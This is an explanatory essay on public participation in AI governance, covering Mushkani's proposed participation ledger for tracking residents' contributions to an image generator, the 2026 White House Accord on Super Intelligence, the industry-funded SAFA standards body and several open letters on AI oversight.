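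But participation is still needed alongside elected institutions. No legislature can vote on every rule for a chatbot, so somebody has to settle the details, and the people affected may know things that officials don't. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight sceptical arguments that they consider plausible but mistaken. They accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks and object mainly to dismissing it too early. Public bodies can also consult badly, as Allegheny County did when it left families out of its records of who took part.

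National elections are also limited because people often use models built in other countries. Voters in Kenya cannot remove the US officials who regulate an American developer. Gabriel argues that governing a territory does not by itself give someone the right to decide how AI is used there, and looks for principles, such as human rights, that have support across many societies. But the most widely accepted rights, such as protection from violence, give no guidance on most of what people ask a chatbot. Rights to goods such as health care offer more guidance but have less support, so someone still has to decide the questions that widely accepted rights leave open.

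Steingrüber and Baum conclude that relying on either experts or the public alone may not be enough. For instance, the public could identify the considerations that matter, and experts could add any the public had missed. Even then, it is unclear how outsiders would know what a developer had done with their contributions.

### A ledger for public contributions

Mushkani's (2026) proposed answer, in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, is a shared record called the participation ledger. The paper's example is a city that uses an image generator to show residents possible designs for a waterfront.

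1. **Contribution.** Residents notice that the pictures leave out continuous paths for wheelchairs. A facilitator records the prompt, the complaint, how others may use it and what the residents were paid.
2. **Change.** The engineers rewrite the shared prompt and add a check that requires ramps and unbroken paths. Their entry in the ledger has to link to the complaint.
3. **Test.** They save a fixed set of prompts with a scoring guide that the residents defined. The first corrected version passes.
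4. **Repeat.** The engineers later update the model and run the same test, and this time it fails.
5. **Voucher.** The facilitator, who acts as the residents' steward, issues a "capability voucher" that pauses the image generator in the city's tool until a new version passes.
6. **Credit.** The ledger credits the residents who contributed the test for catching the fault. The city can convert the credit into payment without publishing their names.

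The repeated test is the most useful part, because a company can keep a promise in one version and break it in the next without anyone noticing, and an ordinary consultation report would not reveal this. The ledger also makes tampering easier to detect. Each entry carries a digital fingerprint computed from its contents, which no longer matches if someone edits the entry later.

Mushkani checked the documents of four AI projects in urban planning for how much of this information they already recorded. Three clearly described how they had recruited people, but only one clearly stated the terms of payment. None fully documented which contributions had led to which changes. Mushkani had co-written papers about three of the four projects, so even a researcher committed to participation had not routinely kept such records.

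Nobody had used the ledger in a live public system when Mushkani proposed it. The only technical trial checked that sample entries fitted the format. The ledger records the reason engineers give for a change, which may not be the real one. Engineers could also leave out complaints they would rather ignore. People might submit poor tests to earn credits, and detailed records could expose residents who criticised the city. Filling in every field could become a substitute for sharing power.

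A voucher lets residents stop a system only if the city agrees to obey it, or if the city's contract requires the supplier to. Otherwise, the ledger is a more thorough record of advice that the city can ignore. The ledger also doesn't settle who chose the residents or the question, although it would make those choices easier to see.

### The White House accord and the companies' standards body

In the autumn of 2026, US companies and officials made much larger decisions with little public involvement. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six major AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms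 as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the agreement legal force.

An elected president signed the accord, but Congress did not vote on it, so it may not meet the demand that elected institutions decide. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026), an opinion article, describes a process that was hard for outsiders to influence or even follow. Trump had earlier threatened the companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow AI development. The accord lets them meet to agree on safety standards, which antitrust law might otherwise discourage. The morning after the signing, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces that law, revealed that the agency was already investigating several signatories. Austin worries that officials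 can approve cooperation they like and threaten companies over the rest.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also creating a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which they will fund. It is meant to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. The companies say they modelled it on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. Austin objects that a public regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA, but no public body supervises SAFA.

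SAFA could still be useful. Companies that share reports of dangerous failures may prevent similar ones, and engineers don't need a public vote to agree on a format for the reports. But if SAFA decided how much danger is acceptable, it would need a better claim to legitimacy, because people who never agreed to the risk would bear part of it. Austin cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. The poll is good evidence that the public wants outside standards, but not that people would accept the ones SAFA writes.

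Several groups tried to influence these decisions through open letters, which Pielemeier compares.

| Open letter, 2026 | Who signed | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | 1,386 employees of leading AI companies | US government help to gain time for safety work and stronger oversight |
| *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, September | More than 200 academics, evaluators and civil society representatives | Enforced conditions for credible outside evaluation |
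| *Trust Needs Evidence*, October | 141 people from academia, civil society, companies and government | Independent evaluation under internationally shared standards |
| *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance*, October | 84 academics, civil society groups and technical experts | Inclusive oversight based on human rights |

Pielemeier directs one of the two organisations that lead the project behind the last letter. The letter's signatories, mostly from outside the rich West, are not a representative sample, and no one elected them to speak for their regions. Their strongest claim is that people in those regions are affected by American AI but cannot vote in American elections and have no part in the accord.

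A US regulator with authority over SAFA would give Americans a way to challenge its standards, but would do little for anyone else. SAFA could begin to fix this by giving people from other countries voting seats on the committee that writes its incident rules. It could also ask an independently run panel of citizens from several countries which risks companies should have to report. Before the panel meets, SAFA could promise to adopt the panel's list or publish its reasons for each item it rejects.
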